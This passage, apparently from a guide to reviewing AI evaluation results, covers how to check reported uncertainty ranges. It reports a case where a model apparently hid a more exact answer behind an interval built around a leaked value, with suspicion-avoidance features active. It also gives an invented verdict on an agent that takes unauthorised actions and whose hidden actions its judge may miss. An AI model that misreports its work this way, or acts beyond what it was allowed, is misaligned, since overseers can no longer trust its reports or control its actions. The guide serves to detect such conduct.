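Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found no sign of bad intent when the model wrote the search, but features that Anthropic associates with avoiding suspicion were active when the model chose the interval. Anthropic didn't see this kind of cover-up in the final version.

This is the reverse of false precision, since the model had a more exact answer than it reported. Checking coverage wouldn't expose it, because a range built around a leaked answer always contains the true value. The reviewer would have to recalculate the interval from the data and the stated method, and ask for the code and logs if the result didn't match the reported interval. This is worth doing whenever an AI system has analysed the results.

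Wide ranges often reflect real uncertainty. METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. "At least 16 hours" sounds like a lower bound, but the interval starts at 8.5 hours. A verdict should make clear which figure is the estimate and which is the bound.

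### A model verdict

In this invented example, a developer reports that its new agent takes unauthorised actions in 0.4% ± 0.1% of sessions, down from 1.0% ± 0.3% for the old agent, and therefore meets the company's limit of 1%. After the checks, a reviewer might write:

> The new agent probably takes fewer unauthorised actions than the old one, but the developer's range is too narrow. About half of the reported fall comes from a new definition, which leaves out actions the agent later reversed. The old agent's rate under that definition was 0.7%. The best estimate for the new agent in real use is 0.4% of sessions, with a 95% range from 0.13% to 1.2%. Much of that range comes from judgement about how real sessions differ from tests. There is about a 5% chance that the true rate is above 1%. The agent does not yet pass, because the upper end of the range is over the limit. The evidence is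 moderately strong for careless actions but weak for deliberately hidden ones, because nobody has tested whether the judge can detect them. The most useful next step is for people to grade 2,000 randomly chosen real sessions. If they find unauthorised actions in eight or fewer, the upper end will fall to about 0.8%, and the agent will pass for careless actions only.
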